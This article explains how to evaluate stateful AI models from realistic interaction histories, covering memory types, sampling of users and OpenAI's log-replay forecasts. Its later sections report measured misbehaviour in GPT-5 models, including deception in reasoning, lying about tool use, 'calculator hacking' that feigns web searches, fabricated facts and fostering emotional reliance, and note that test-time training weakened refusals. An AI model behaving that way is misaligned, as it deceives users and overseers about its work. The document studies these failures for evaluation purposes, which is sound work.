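# Choosing realistic interaction histories for testing stateful AI models before release

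## What is an accumulated state, and why test from one?

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and outside testers usually score the model's replies to a set of test questions. Each question normally opens a new conversation, so the model has had no earlier contact with the user. In everyday use, many assistants carry something over from earlier interactions, such as the text of a long conversation or notes about the user, and some research systems also change the model's parameters during use. A stateful model is one whose answer depends on what earlier interactions left behind as well as on the current input. Anyone who tests such a model before release also has to decide which interactions to run before the test questions begin.

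The accumulated state is everything left over from earlier interactions that can affect the model's next answer. An interaction history is the ordered record of user inputs, model replies and tool results that produced a state. Tool results are the output of programs that the model calls, such as a web search. The candidate model is the model being tested.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, explains why accumulated state matters for safety. If an agent resets after every task, its designer can reason about one episode at a time: with a clean prompt and authorised tool calls, the agent behaves well. If the agent keeps preferences, permissions or traces of past mistakes, any of these can shape its next action, so checking the current prompt is no longer enough to tell whether that action is safe.

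### The reply rule and the update rule

Two rules are enough to describe a stateful model. At step t, the user's input is x_t, the state is s_t and the reply is y_t.

Reply rule: the model draws y_t from p(y | x_t, s_t)

Update rule: s_(t+1) = U(s_t, x_t, y_t)

The p in the reply rule is a probability distribution over possible replies, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The U in the update rule is whatever turns the old state into the new one. In a plain chatbot, U appends the message and the reply to the conversation. In a product with memory, U also includes the program that writes notes about the user. The fresh state, s_0, is the state before any interaction.

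*AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for the memory of chat assistants, combines the same two rules into one formula, in which an input and a memory give a reply and a new memory. The memory can be text in the conversation, snippets in an external index or the model's own parameters. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) has a finer-grained version. Its state changes after every token (a word or piece of a word) while the parameters from training stay fixed, so a model can be stateful even when its parameters don't change.

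### Where the state lives

The most familiar place for state to accumulate is the context window, the stretch of text a model can read at once. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026, the hosted model Qwen3.5-Plus has a window of one million tokens by default, enough for a very long conversation. The state may still lack part of the history that produced it. In most of the search agents Alibaba built on Qwen3.5, the software deletes earlier tool results once their total length passes a threshold.

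Stored text memory sits outside the context window, and software brings it back into later conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's version, which OpenAI has to run for hundreds of millions of users over several years. The first version, in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats. The 2026 version revises its entries as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore is changed to describe a past one. Because the state can change while the user is away, U has to include the background process and the passage of time for a product of this kind.

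Recurrent state is less visible because it consists of numbers inside the model. In a standard attention layer, which relates each token to earlier ones, the cache of earlier tokens grows with the text. A linear attention layer instead compresses the earlier text into a matrix of fixed size. Qwen3.5 alternates between the two designs (*Beyond K/V Caches*, 2026), and its linear layers are a type called Gated DeltaNet. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, uses a close relative called Kimi Delta Attention. According to *STEPQuant* (2026), the matrix must persist from token to token for each active request. It does not by itself carry anything into a later conversation.

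Fast weights are parameters that the model itself updates while people use it. A system can also put such updates into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters on top of an unchanged model, and save one adapter per user. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) limits this category to parameters that can still change from experience after deployment, which excludes ordinary pretrained weights. One research system, *ProTTT* (2026), stores information about a user through test-time training, which means training on the user's data during use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, and the model's edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems.

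Context windows and stored text are in wide use, and recurrent state has reached large public models. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of an earlier model, Kimi Linear, and *HydraHead* (2026) notes that industrial-grade models have adopted Gated DeltaNet. Weights that keep changing during use are not in wide use. Fan and colleagues describe the normal practice as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it, and *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that today's agents keep a user's memory in text. The latter paper also tested memory stored in weights, which did well on recent material but faded as facts aged, and the model could not tell when a fact had never been stored.

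Research on the subject is growing quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 24 papers on test-time training and related memory methods, and concluded that most of the evidence does not cover deployed behaviour, where a user mentions something once and the model acts on it later. Neither paper surveys what companies run in private, but both suggest that changing weights are mainly a research matter in 2026. Most direct evidence about accumulated state comes from assistants with fixed weights, so applying it to models that rewrite their weights is an extrapolation.

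### The same inputs in a different order

Recurrent state and fast weights have much of their mathematics in common. *MemBodied* (2026) traces the idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on fast-weight memories in 1992, through a 2021 reinterpretation of linear attention as a fast-weight system, to the delta rule of the DeltaNet layer. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write the delta rule as follows:

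S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t k_t (v_t − S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

S is the memory matrix. The key k_t is a vector that works like an address, and the value v_t is what the layer should store there. The product S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t is what the memory currently returns at that address, so the bracketed term is the error. The factor β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the update corrects. With a key of length 1 and β_t = 1, the new value replaces the old one at that key.

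A small example shows how the order of inputs affects the state. If each value is a single number, the state s is just two numbers, and the rule becomes new s = s + (v − s·k) k. The reading s·k is the sum of the products of matching entries. Input A has key (1, 0) and value 1, and input B has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 2. Both keys have length 1, and the state starts at (0, 0).

| Step | A, then B | B, then A |
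|---|---|---|
| State after one input | (1, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Reading at the next input's key | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Error to correct | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| Final state | (1.84, 1.12) | (1.00, 1.60) |
| Later reading at A's key | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Later reading at B's key | 2.00 | 1.88 |

In each column, the most recent value is exact and the older one has shifted. A later question that uses A's key returns 1.84 from one state and 1.00 from the other, although both states come from the same two inputs.

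The final state depends on the order of the inputs because the keys overlap. If the keys were at right angles, writing B would not change the reading at A's key, and both orders would end in the same state. Plain linear attention, which only adds associations and never subtracts an old reading, would also end in one state, (2.2, 1.6), in either order. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay that shrinks older content at every step, so order can matter there even when the keys are at right angles. Order can also change the keys, since Qwen3.5's linear layers compute each key from the current token and a short window of earlier ones.

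Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Update Counts* that, for a fixed set of deterministic update types, knowing how many times each type ran is enough to determine the final state, whatever the order, if and only if every pair of updates commutes, meaning that swapping the two makes no difference. A tester who reports only that a model "had 500 updates" has therefore not specified its state.

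Their experiments show how much such a total can leave out. They took a model of about 760 million parameters with a built-in memory, divided its 24 layers into four groups, and varied how often each group updated. All 24 schedules made the same number of updates, but accuracy at finding one fact in a long text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%. This experiment varied where the updates happened, not their order. In another comparison, they matched 1,600 pairs of runs on model, starting point, update strength and the complete sequence of events, and both runs in every pair ended in the same state. A second tester therefore needs the full ordered history.

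### Building a state, then probing it

To test from an accumulated state, the tester first runs an interaction history through the candidate model, so that the update rule produces a state. The tester then presents a probe (a test input for measuring behaviour in that state) and scores the reply. The usual test, which starts from a new conversation, is the special case where the history is empty.

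A probe is also an input, so under the update rule it changes the state being tested. If a tester asks twenty questions in a row, the twentieth reply comes from a state that contains the previous nineteen exchanges. To measure one state with many probes, the tester has to start each probe from the same saved copy, or checkpoint. What the checkpoint must contain depends on where the state is stored.

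AMEMGYM uses this design to test memory rather than safety. A language model plays a user whose circumstances, such as their job or their level of experience with a hobby, change over ten periods. The assistant answers the evaluation questions at the start and again after each period. There are 20 user profiles with 10 questions each, so the assistant answers 200 questions at each of 11 points in the history, and a tester can see whether and when an answer goes wrong. A safety tester could keep the same structure and replace the memory questions with requests the model should refuse.

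For models that change their weights, Song and colleagues add the condition that the original text must be gone from the context before the probe. Otherwise the model can read the answer there, and the test does not measure what the update stored. They also show why the tester should score what the model writes. In models of three sizes, they made a single adapter update on each of a set of invented facts. The update made the correct answers more probable according to the usual training measure, but recall stayed at zero when the models had to produce the facts in their own words. A tester who watched only the training measure would have reported learning that no user could observe.

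### From one state to a deployed failure rate

Let f(s) be the probability that the candidate model fails when it is in state s, averaged over the probes. A failure could be a harmful answer, a wrong refusal or whatever else the test is about. Let P(s) be the share of real requests that reach the model in state s. The deployed failure rate is then an average over states:

R = Σ_s P(s) f(s)

The states and their shares form the target population, which the test is meant to describe. A test that starts from new conversations measures only f(s_0). That number equals R if everyone always starts afresh or if the state doesn't affect failures. Otherwise, the two are equal only by coincidence.

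There is evidence that the state affects a model's behavior. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) that updating weights on a request alone, then discarding the update, weakened refusals in several smaller open models but left larger ones nearly unaffected. Nothing accumulated in that experiment, so it cannot show what months of updates would do. For assistants with fixed weights, the nearest evidence comes from researchers who used real users' own contexts to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

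A made-up example shows how far f(s_0) and R can drift apart.

| State | Share of requests | Failure rate in that state | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Moderate use | 70% | 0.4% | 0.28% |
| Long history | 10% | 12% | 1.20% |
| All requests | 100% | | 1.50% |

A tester who opens a new conversation for every probe finds failures in 0.1% of requests, while users encounter them in 1.5%. Four fifths of the failures users encounter occur in the 10% of requests that follow a long history. Testing from the moderately used state as well would barely help, since its failure rate is only 0.4%. Users' average failure rate can also be lower than the rate in new conversations, for instance if stored notes about a user's allergies prevent dangerous advice.

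The shares matter as much as the failure rates. Suppose the tester measures all three rates correctly but believes that only 2% of requests come after a long history, when the true share is 10%, and counts the other 8% as moderate use. The estimate of R then drops from 1.5% to about 0.57%.

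## Which users and moments should the test states represent?

The last calculation used shares of requests, so a person who sends a thousand requests counts a thousand times. A tester could equally count each person once, which would give different shares and a different failure rate from the same logs. Test histories can be representative only of a particular population, called the target population, and the tester has to name it before anyone can check whether the histories represent it.

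### Counting people or counting replies

Suppose an assistant has 100 users. Over six months, 90 light users take 10 turns each (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) and 10 heavy users take 1,000 turns each. That is 900 turns from light users and 10,000 from heavy users, so the heaviest 10% of users account for about 92% of the turns.

If a tester draws one of the 10,900 turns at random, the state just before it contains about 459 turns on average. If the tester instead draws a person at random and then one of that person's turns, the average falls to 54, and more than half of the states contain five or fewer turns. The tester can also fix a date, such as six months after launch, and take a random user's state on that day. Nine in ten of those states contain 10 turns and the rest contain 1,000.

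In symbols, with f(s) as before, user i takes n_i turns, s_it is the state just before turn t, and there are N users:

Random turn: R_turn = Σ_i Σ_t f(s_it) / Σ_i n_i

Random user: R_user = (1/N) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t f(s_it)

Random user at time T: R_T = (1/N_T) Σ_i f(s_i(T))

N_T is the number of users who count at time T, and the last sum includes only those users. The deployed failure rate R from the previous section is R_turn. The choice of rate can reverse a comparison between two models, as in this invented case where model A fails mostly with heavy users and model B mostly with light ones.

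| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on light users' turns | 0.1% | 2% |
| Failure rate on heavy users' turns | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of all replies that are bad (R_turn) | 1.84% | 0.26% |
| Average user's failure rate (R_user) | 0.29% | 1.81% |
| People out of 100 who get at least one bad reply | 10.9 | 22.8 |

Model A produces seven times as many bad replies as model B, but model B affects twice as many people. Sampling random turns suits questions about volume, such as how much insecure code a coding assistant will write. Sampling random users suits questions about how many people are affected, such as how many will receive dangerous medical advice. Sampling at a fixed date suits questions about drift, such as whether a model still refuses the same requests after six months as in the first week.

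R_user alone doesn't give the number of people affected. The last row of the table also assumes that replies fail independently, which is doubtful for a stateful model. One wrong note in a user's memory could cause fifty bad replies to the same person, so the same number of bad replies would reach fewer people. To count the people affected, the tester has to probe throughout each sampled user's history and record whether anything went wrong.

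Turn sampling also has a weakness, because in this example it depends almost entirely on ten people's habits. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much one person can affect the results in a log of 202 conversations from four users. In the pooled data, 48% of the statistical patterns that looked significant failed a stricter test. Excluding the dominant user raised that figure to 68%.

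Readers of a test's results may also care about different users than the tester did. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) raises this problem with public rankings of language models, whose users rely on other people's choices about what to include and how to average it. A tester can reduce the problem by publishing the failure rate for each group of states and the number of histories used to calculate it. Others can then weight the groups differently without rerunning the test.

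### How uneven is real use?

Published figures show a less extreme version of the pattern in the invented example. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users at Duke University's hospitals gave to an assistant called Scout. The fifth of users with the most tasks per active day produced 59% of all tasks, an average of about 90 each, compared with 16 for everyone else. Because this ranking used pace rather than total use, the fifth with the most tasks overall must account for at least 59%. A fast pace doesn't guarantee a long history, since 12% of these intensive users were active on only one day.

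*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the number of days a person is active on Microsoft's Bing Copilot follows a power law with a cutoff. Most people are active on a few days, and a small number on very many. Usage also varies by age. Harvard University (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages, based on an analysis that excluded minors.

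These figures measure activity, which is only a rough guide to accumulated state. Scout kept no memory between tasks, so even its busiest users accumulated no state from one task to the next. David Deming, who co-wrote the ChatGPT analysis, notes in the newsletter forklightning that many people keep everything in one endless conversation. Someone who sends 1,000 messages that way leaves a very different context from someone who opens 200 short conversations. A tester therefore needs the distribution of conversation lengths and memory settings as well as message counts.

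Hicke and Tomlinson also found that people who would become heavy users already differed from lighter users in their earliest conversations, writing more complex messages and bringing more professional tasks. A tester therefore can't create a realistic state for a heavy user by repeating a light user's conversations until the history is long enough.

### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs described the operational profile, which quantifies how people will use a system. The tester lists the kinds of use, assigns each a probability and runs tests in those proportions. The basic unit is an operation, which StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines as a major task that returns control to the system when complete.

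The worked example in Musa (1999) is a telephone product called Fone Follower. Voice calls that someone answers, with no pager involved, have probability 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17, and fax calls 0.15. If 1,000 tests are divided in proportion, these operations get 180, 170 and 150. The failure rate in testing then estimates the failure rate in use, and if the testers run out of time, the most common operations will have been tested most.

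*More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), a course on Musa's method, combines the operational profile, which records how often each operation occurs, with information on how critical each operation is. A rare operation can then get more tests than its share of use, provided the tester corrects for this with importance weights when estimating an overall rate.

For a stateful model, the profile has to list combinations of request and state. Suppose half of all requests are health questions, half of all requests come after a long history, and the model fails only on health questions after a long history, 4% of the time. If question type and history length are unrelated, a quarter of requests combine the two, and the overall failure rate is 1%. If every health question comes after a long history, the rate is 2%, and if none does, it is zero. A test can therefore match both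 proportions and still misestimate the failure rate by a factor of two or more. Sampling whole histories from real users, together with the requests that followed them, preserves the combinations.

### How the population changes after launch

Even an accurate profile goes out of date, because states get older. Suppose 100 people start using a new assistant each month and keep using it at the rates Yeh and colleagues measured for Scout. The table shows who is active in the fourth month, with invented failure rates.

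| Months since first use | Active users | Share of active users | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 59.8 | 23% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 54.3 | 21% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 47.5 | 18% | 1.0% |

In the launch month every user is new, and the average user's failure rate is 0.1%. By the fourth month it is 0.46%, although the model and its failure rate in any given state have not changed. A test that represents users at launch would give the correct average for that period but underestimate the fourth month's.

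Rapid growth makes this ageing hard to see in a random sample of users. Scout opened to the whole hospital system in July 2026, and 67% of the users in the study had started in its final 29 days. A random user from that month would usually be a newcomer, even though the earliest users had started ten months earlier. Testers who want to cover old states need to specify time since each person's first use as well as time since launch.

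A new model may inherit its predecessor's notes, so that on its first day long-standing users arrive with years of memory it did not write. Ding and colleagues describe how a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the software retrieves it more readily. States can also age while nobody uses them. In *State of AI* (2026), a usage report based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to several hundred models, some groups of DeepSeek users became more active again after an initial decline. With a stateful model, such users would return to whatever state they had left.

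The users and their habits change as well. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that among users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether newcomers or existing users drive changes in usage. On Bing Copilot, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks between April and September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individuals and traced the broad changes in that period to new users with different habits; existing users barely changed. For ChatGPT, Deming attributes more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages to groups who had already signed up. Both findings can be true, because a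 group's mix of messages shifts when some members leave or send more, even if nobody's habits change. Only the Copilot study followed the same people over time. On its evidence, a tester who updates an old sample should add recent newcomers, not just extend the histories of earlier users.

New features create histories that older logs can't contain. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that the share of OpenRouter's tokens from requests in which the model calls an external tool rose from almost zero in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Reweighting 2024 logs could not have produced enough realistic tool-using histories to match that share. Features also disappear. Scout's option to search a patient's entire record accounted for 32% of tasks in May 2026 and none after June, so a sample from May would include many tasks that users could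 no longer run.

### People who leave

How quickly people leave depends heavily on the product. Of Scout's users, 59.8% were active one month after the month they started, 47.5% after three months and 45.9% after six. Borri and colleagues studied new accounts on OpenRouter for five large model providers. Between 41% and 58% used the same provider again within twelve weeks, and only 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week. These figures are not directly comparable with Scout's, which count activity by month rather than by week. OpenRouter probably also over-represents developers, who can switch providers easily, and 70% of its users have tried at least two providers. Neither set of figures measures how long people stay with a consumer assistant that remembers them.

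In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) modelled how long people kept using a chatbot and found that more variety in their first three to five sessions predicted a substantially longer stay. Old states therefore also come disproportionately from people who experimented at the start.

Drop-out is most misleading when the failure itself drives people away. Suppose the model develops a harmful state with 20 of 100 users in the first month. By six months, 15 of those 20 have left, along with 40 of the other 80. A tester who samples only the 45 remaining users finds a harmful state in 5 of them, or 11%, although 20% of the original users were affected.

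Whether to include people who left depends on the question. If testers want to know how the model will treat its users in month six, N_T should contain only those still active. If they want to know how many people the model has harmed by then, they should count everyone who started, including the full histories of those who left. Sampling users at a fixed time can easily exclude leavers. In *How Organizations Use AI*, for example, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared workers' use of ChatGPT Enterprise 26 weeks after each organisation adopted it, using 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. They included only organisations with an active workspace in that week, so any that had cancelled by then were absent.

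### People the sample never includes

Consent and product rules exclude further groups before sampling begins. OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations sampled user turns uniformly but left out Enterprise accounts, Temporary Chats and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Some people may opt out because their conversations are unusually sensitive, and those may be the conversations a safety tester most needs.

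Studies that recruit volunteers lose people in other ways. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) targeted college students in the United States. More than 500 people answered the screening survey, the researchers invited 80, 50 consented and 38 reached the final analysis. Only people who had used a language model on at least four days in the previous week qualified. Even in this fairly uniform group, the number of queries per person over two weeks ranged from 14 to 277.

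Stratified sampling can fill some of these gaps. The tester divides the population into groups, samples each separately, and weights each group's failure rate by its actual share of the population. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 Copilot users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or more. This gave them plenty of heavy users but far too many to represent typical use, so they also drew a separate random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day.

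The same method can correct for uneven consent. Suppose heavy users of model A from the earlier table are 10% of all users but only 4% of those who consent. The average failure rate per user is then 0.18% in the consenting sample. Weighting heavy users to 10% gives the true figure, 0.29%. Weights can also change which model looks best. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of money-laundering detection, the leading model on the reduced test set lost first place when the researchers weighted the results to match the full data. The weighted scores were close to what a model would get by flagging every transaction, so they are weak evidence about which model is better.

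Reweighting works only if the sample includes people from each group who resemble the group's missing members. Jain and colleagues stratified their invitations by gender and political views, but the final sample contained only one very conservative woman. Giving her results a large weight would treat one person's habits as typical of the whole group. People who use an assistant once a month had no chance of entering the study, so reweighting can't make the sample represent them.

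If the logs omit a group of users entirely, the tester can only give a range for the overall failure rate. Suppose 30% of users never appear in the logs, and the other 70% have an average failure rate of 0.29%. If u is the unknown rate among the missing users, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.29% + 0.3 × u. Without any assumption about u, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 30.2%. If the tester assumes that the missing users' rate is at most ten times the observed one, the upper limit falls to about 1.1%. More logs from people who already consent would not narrow either range much.

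## How well does replaying logged conversations predict behaviour?

A company that already runs an assistant can take test histories from its own logs, which contain both real users' conversations and the requests that followed. In replay, the tester keeps the earlier part of a logged conversation, called the prefix, fixed and lets the candidate model write the next reply. OpenAI has used replay to forecast how often several ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations after release.

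Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll of OpenAI published an early version of the method in December 2025. OpenAI's safety report from the same month, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), used a different source of realistic traffic, A/B tests in which some real users try a new model before its general release. Automated monitors checked GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning in a large sample of these conversations and found deception 1.6% of the time. A/B tests produce histories that contain the new model's own replies, but they expose users to a model that the company is still testing.

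Replay avoids that exposure. OpenAI included a pilot of it in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026). According to the card, the earlier research had been able to predict whether a behaviour would become much more common, even though live conditions are hard to reconstruct. The full study, by Williams and colleagues, followed in June.

### Five steps from a log to a forecast

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

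1. The researchers draw user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen user message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model answers that message in a software environment that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
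4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each category and count how many replies the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with it. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each behaviour became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rate was.

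r(X → Y) is the share of flagged replies when the candidate model X answers prefixes from the current model Y's logs. The method uses this share to estimate r(X), the share of flagged replies once people are using X. Because the researchers sample turns rather than people, the estimate corresponds to R_turn from the previous section, not to the number of people affected.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. All four releases were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They provided three forecasts, each from one model to the next. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecast without seeing the outcome and reconstructed the other two afterwards.

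Each forecast covered 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI's policies rule out, such as help with violent crime or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine cover the model's conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool or promising to keep working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation. The counts leave out OpenAI's other safeguards, which block some violations, so users should see fewer violations than the forecasts suggest.

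### Forecasting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from deployment simulation with forecasts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

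Part of this gap comes from the extremism category, where no model failed any of the hard prompts. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change for all three releases, which the researchers counted as three misses. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and hard prompts score 7 out of 10. If smaller changes count as well, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and hard prompts in 16. The score of 12 out of 13 also covers only behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5, which a tester can't identify before release because only the forecast change is available then.

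Replay has an advantage in predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, because the tester can simulate both models and compare the results. Any bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. For hate speech, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. The real rates were higher, at 17.8 and 39.0, but the increase was similar.

### Forecasting the rate itself

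OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 over all the forecasts, where the error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. An error of 2 therefore means that the forecast was twice or half the real rate. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale.

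Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. A tester could assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 in each of the 20 categories. Based on the published rates, that forecast has a correlation of 0.87 with the real GPT-5.4 rates and a median error of about 1.5. The simulation has a correlation of 0.88 and the same median error.

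The two approaches differ more on individual behaviours:

| Behaviour (flags per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

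The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate. For 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation came closer to the actual new rate than the old rate did. The three exceptions were calculator hacking, emotional reliance (replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the assistant) and mental health (replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs). One might expect the last two to develop over a long relationship with an assistant. Two categories are far too few to show that missing history caused the errors, but a tester interested in accumulated state should look at them first.

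### The preregistered tests

Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and the tests they would use to judge them. If q is the real share of flagged replies and p the forecast, the score for one category is:

L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This score is the binomial negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. It measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the true rate.

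The rule gives common behaviours much more influence than rare ones. If the real rate is q and the forecast is f times q, with both small, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is roughly q(f − 1 − ln f). The penalty is about 0.19q for forecasting half the real rate and about 0.31q for forecasting double. The same proportional error therefore gets a penalty 70 times as large for fabricated facts (322 per 100,000) as for extremism (4.6 per 100,000). A tester who cares most about rare and serious failures would need a different score.

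The researchers averaged the difference in score between simulation and each alternative over the categories. They then calculated how often an average at least as favourable to simulation would arise if the sign of each category's difference were random. The results changed twice as the work went on:

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
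|---|---|---|
| Original, registered 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised, registered 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April version followed improvements to the simulation software. GPT-5.4 was public by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day. During the analysis, they found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

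After the corrections, the simulation did not predict behaviour better than GPT-5.2's rates did. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse because it did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, which outweighed a much better score on lying about tools. Compared with Challenging Prompts, it scored better in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues say this second result should not count as confirmatory, because they fixed the mistakes after seeing the outcomes.

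OpenAI's announcement and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* both omit the failed test against GPT-5.2's rates. Because of that result, testers should report the previous model's rate beside every replay forecast. When successive models behave alike, the old rate is easy to obtain and hard to improve on as a forecast. Replay is more useful when a new model behaves differently, as happened with lying about tools.

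### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulation of that model and found that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before release. This was the only new kind of misconduct they knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the evidence for the audit is its success on one rather easy case.

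The simulation was much less accurate at forecasting how often calculator hacking would occur. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. A company that relied on the forecast would have expected the problem almost to disappear, when it actually tripled.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2. This splits the total error into two factors:

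r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the environment error. It compares GPT-5.4's simulated and real behaviour on the same kind of conversations, so any difference must come from the simulation, for instance from tools that respond differently. The second is the prefix error, which measures the change when the histories come from an older model's users and contain that model's replies. The two errors partly cancel when one factor is too high and the other too low.

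The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. External tools are harder to reproduce, because search results and files may have changed since the original conversation.

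Because the prefix errors are small, testers who have only an older model's logs can probably use them, at least when the models are as similar as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Recent logs may reduce these errors further. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) during those weeks, so the variation doesn't come only from users.

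### How rare a failure can the method find?

The researchers also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct at a rate above 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies. They derived this threshold from the sample size of 700,000 replies. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. Each kind could then have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, which requires about 20 expected cases in the sample, or 0.00286%.

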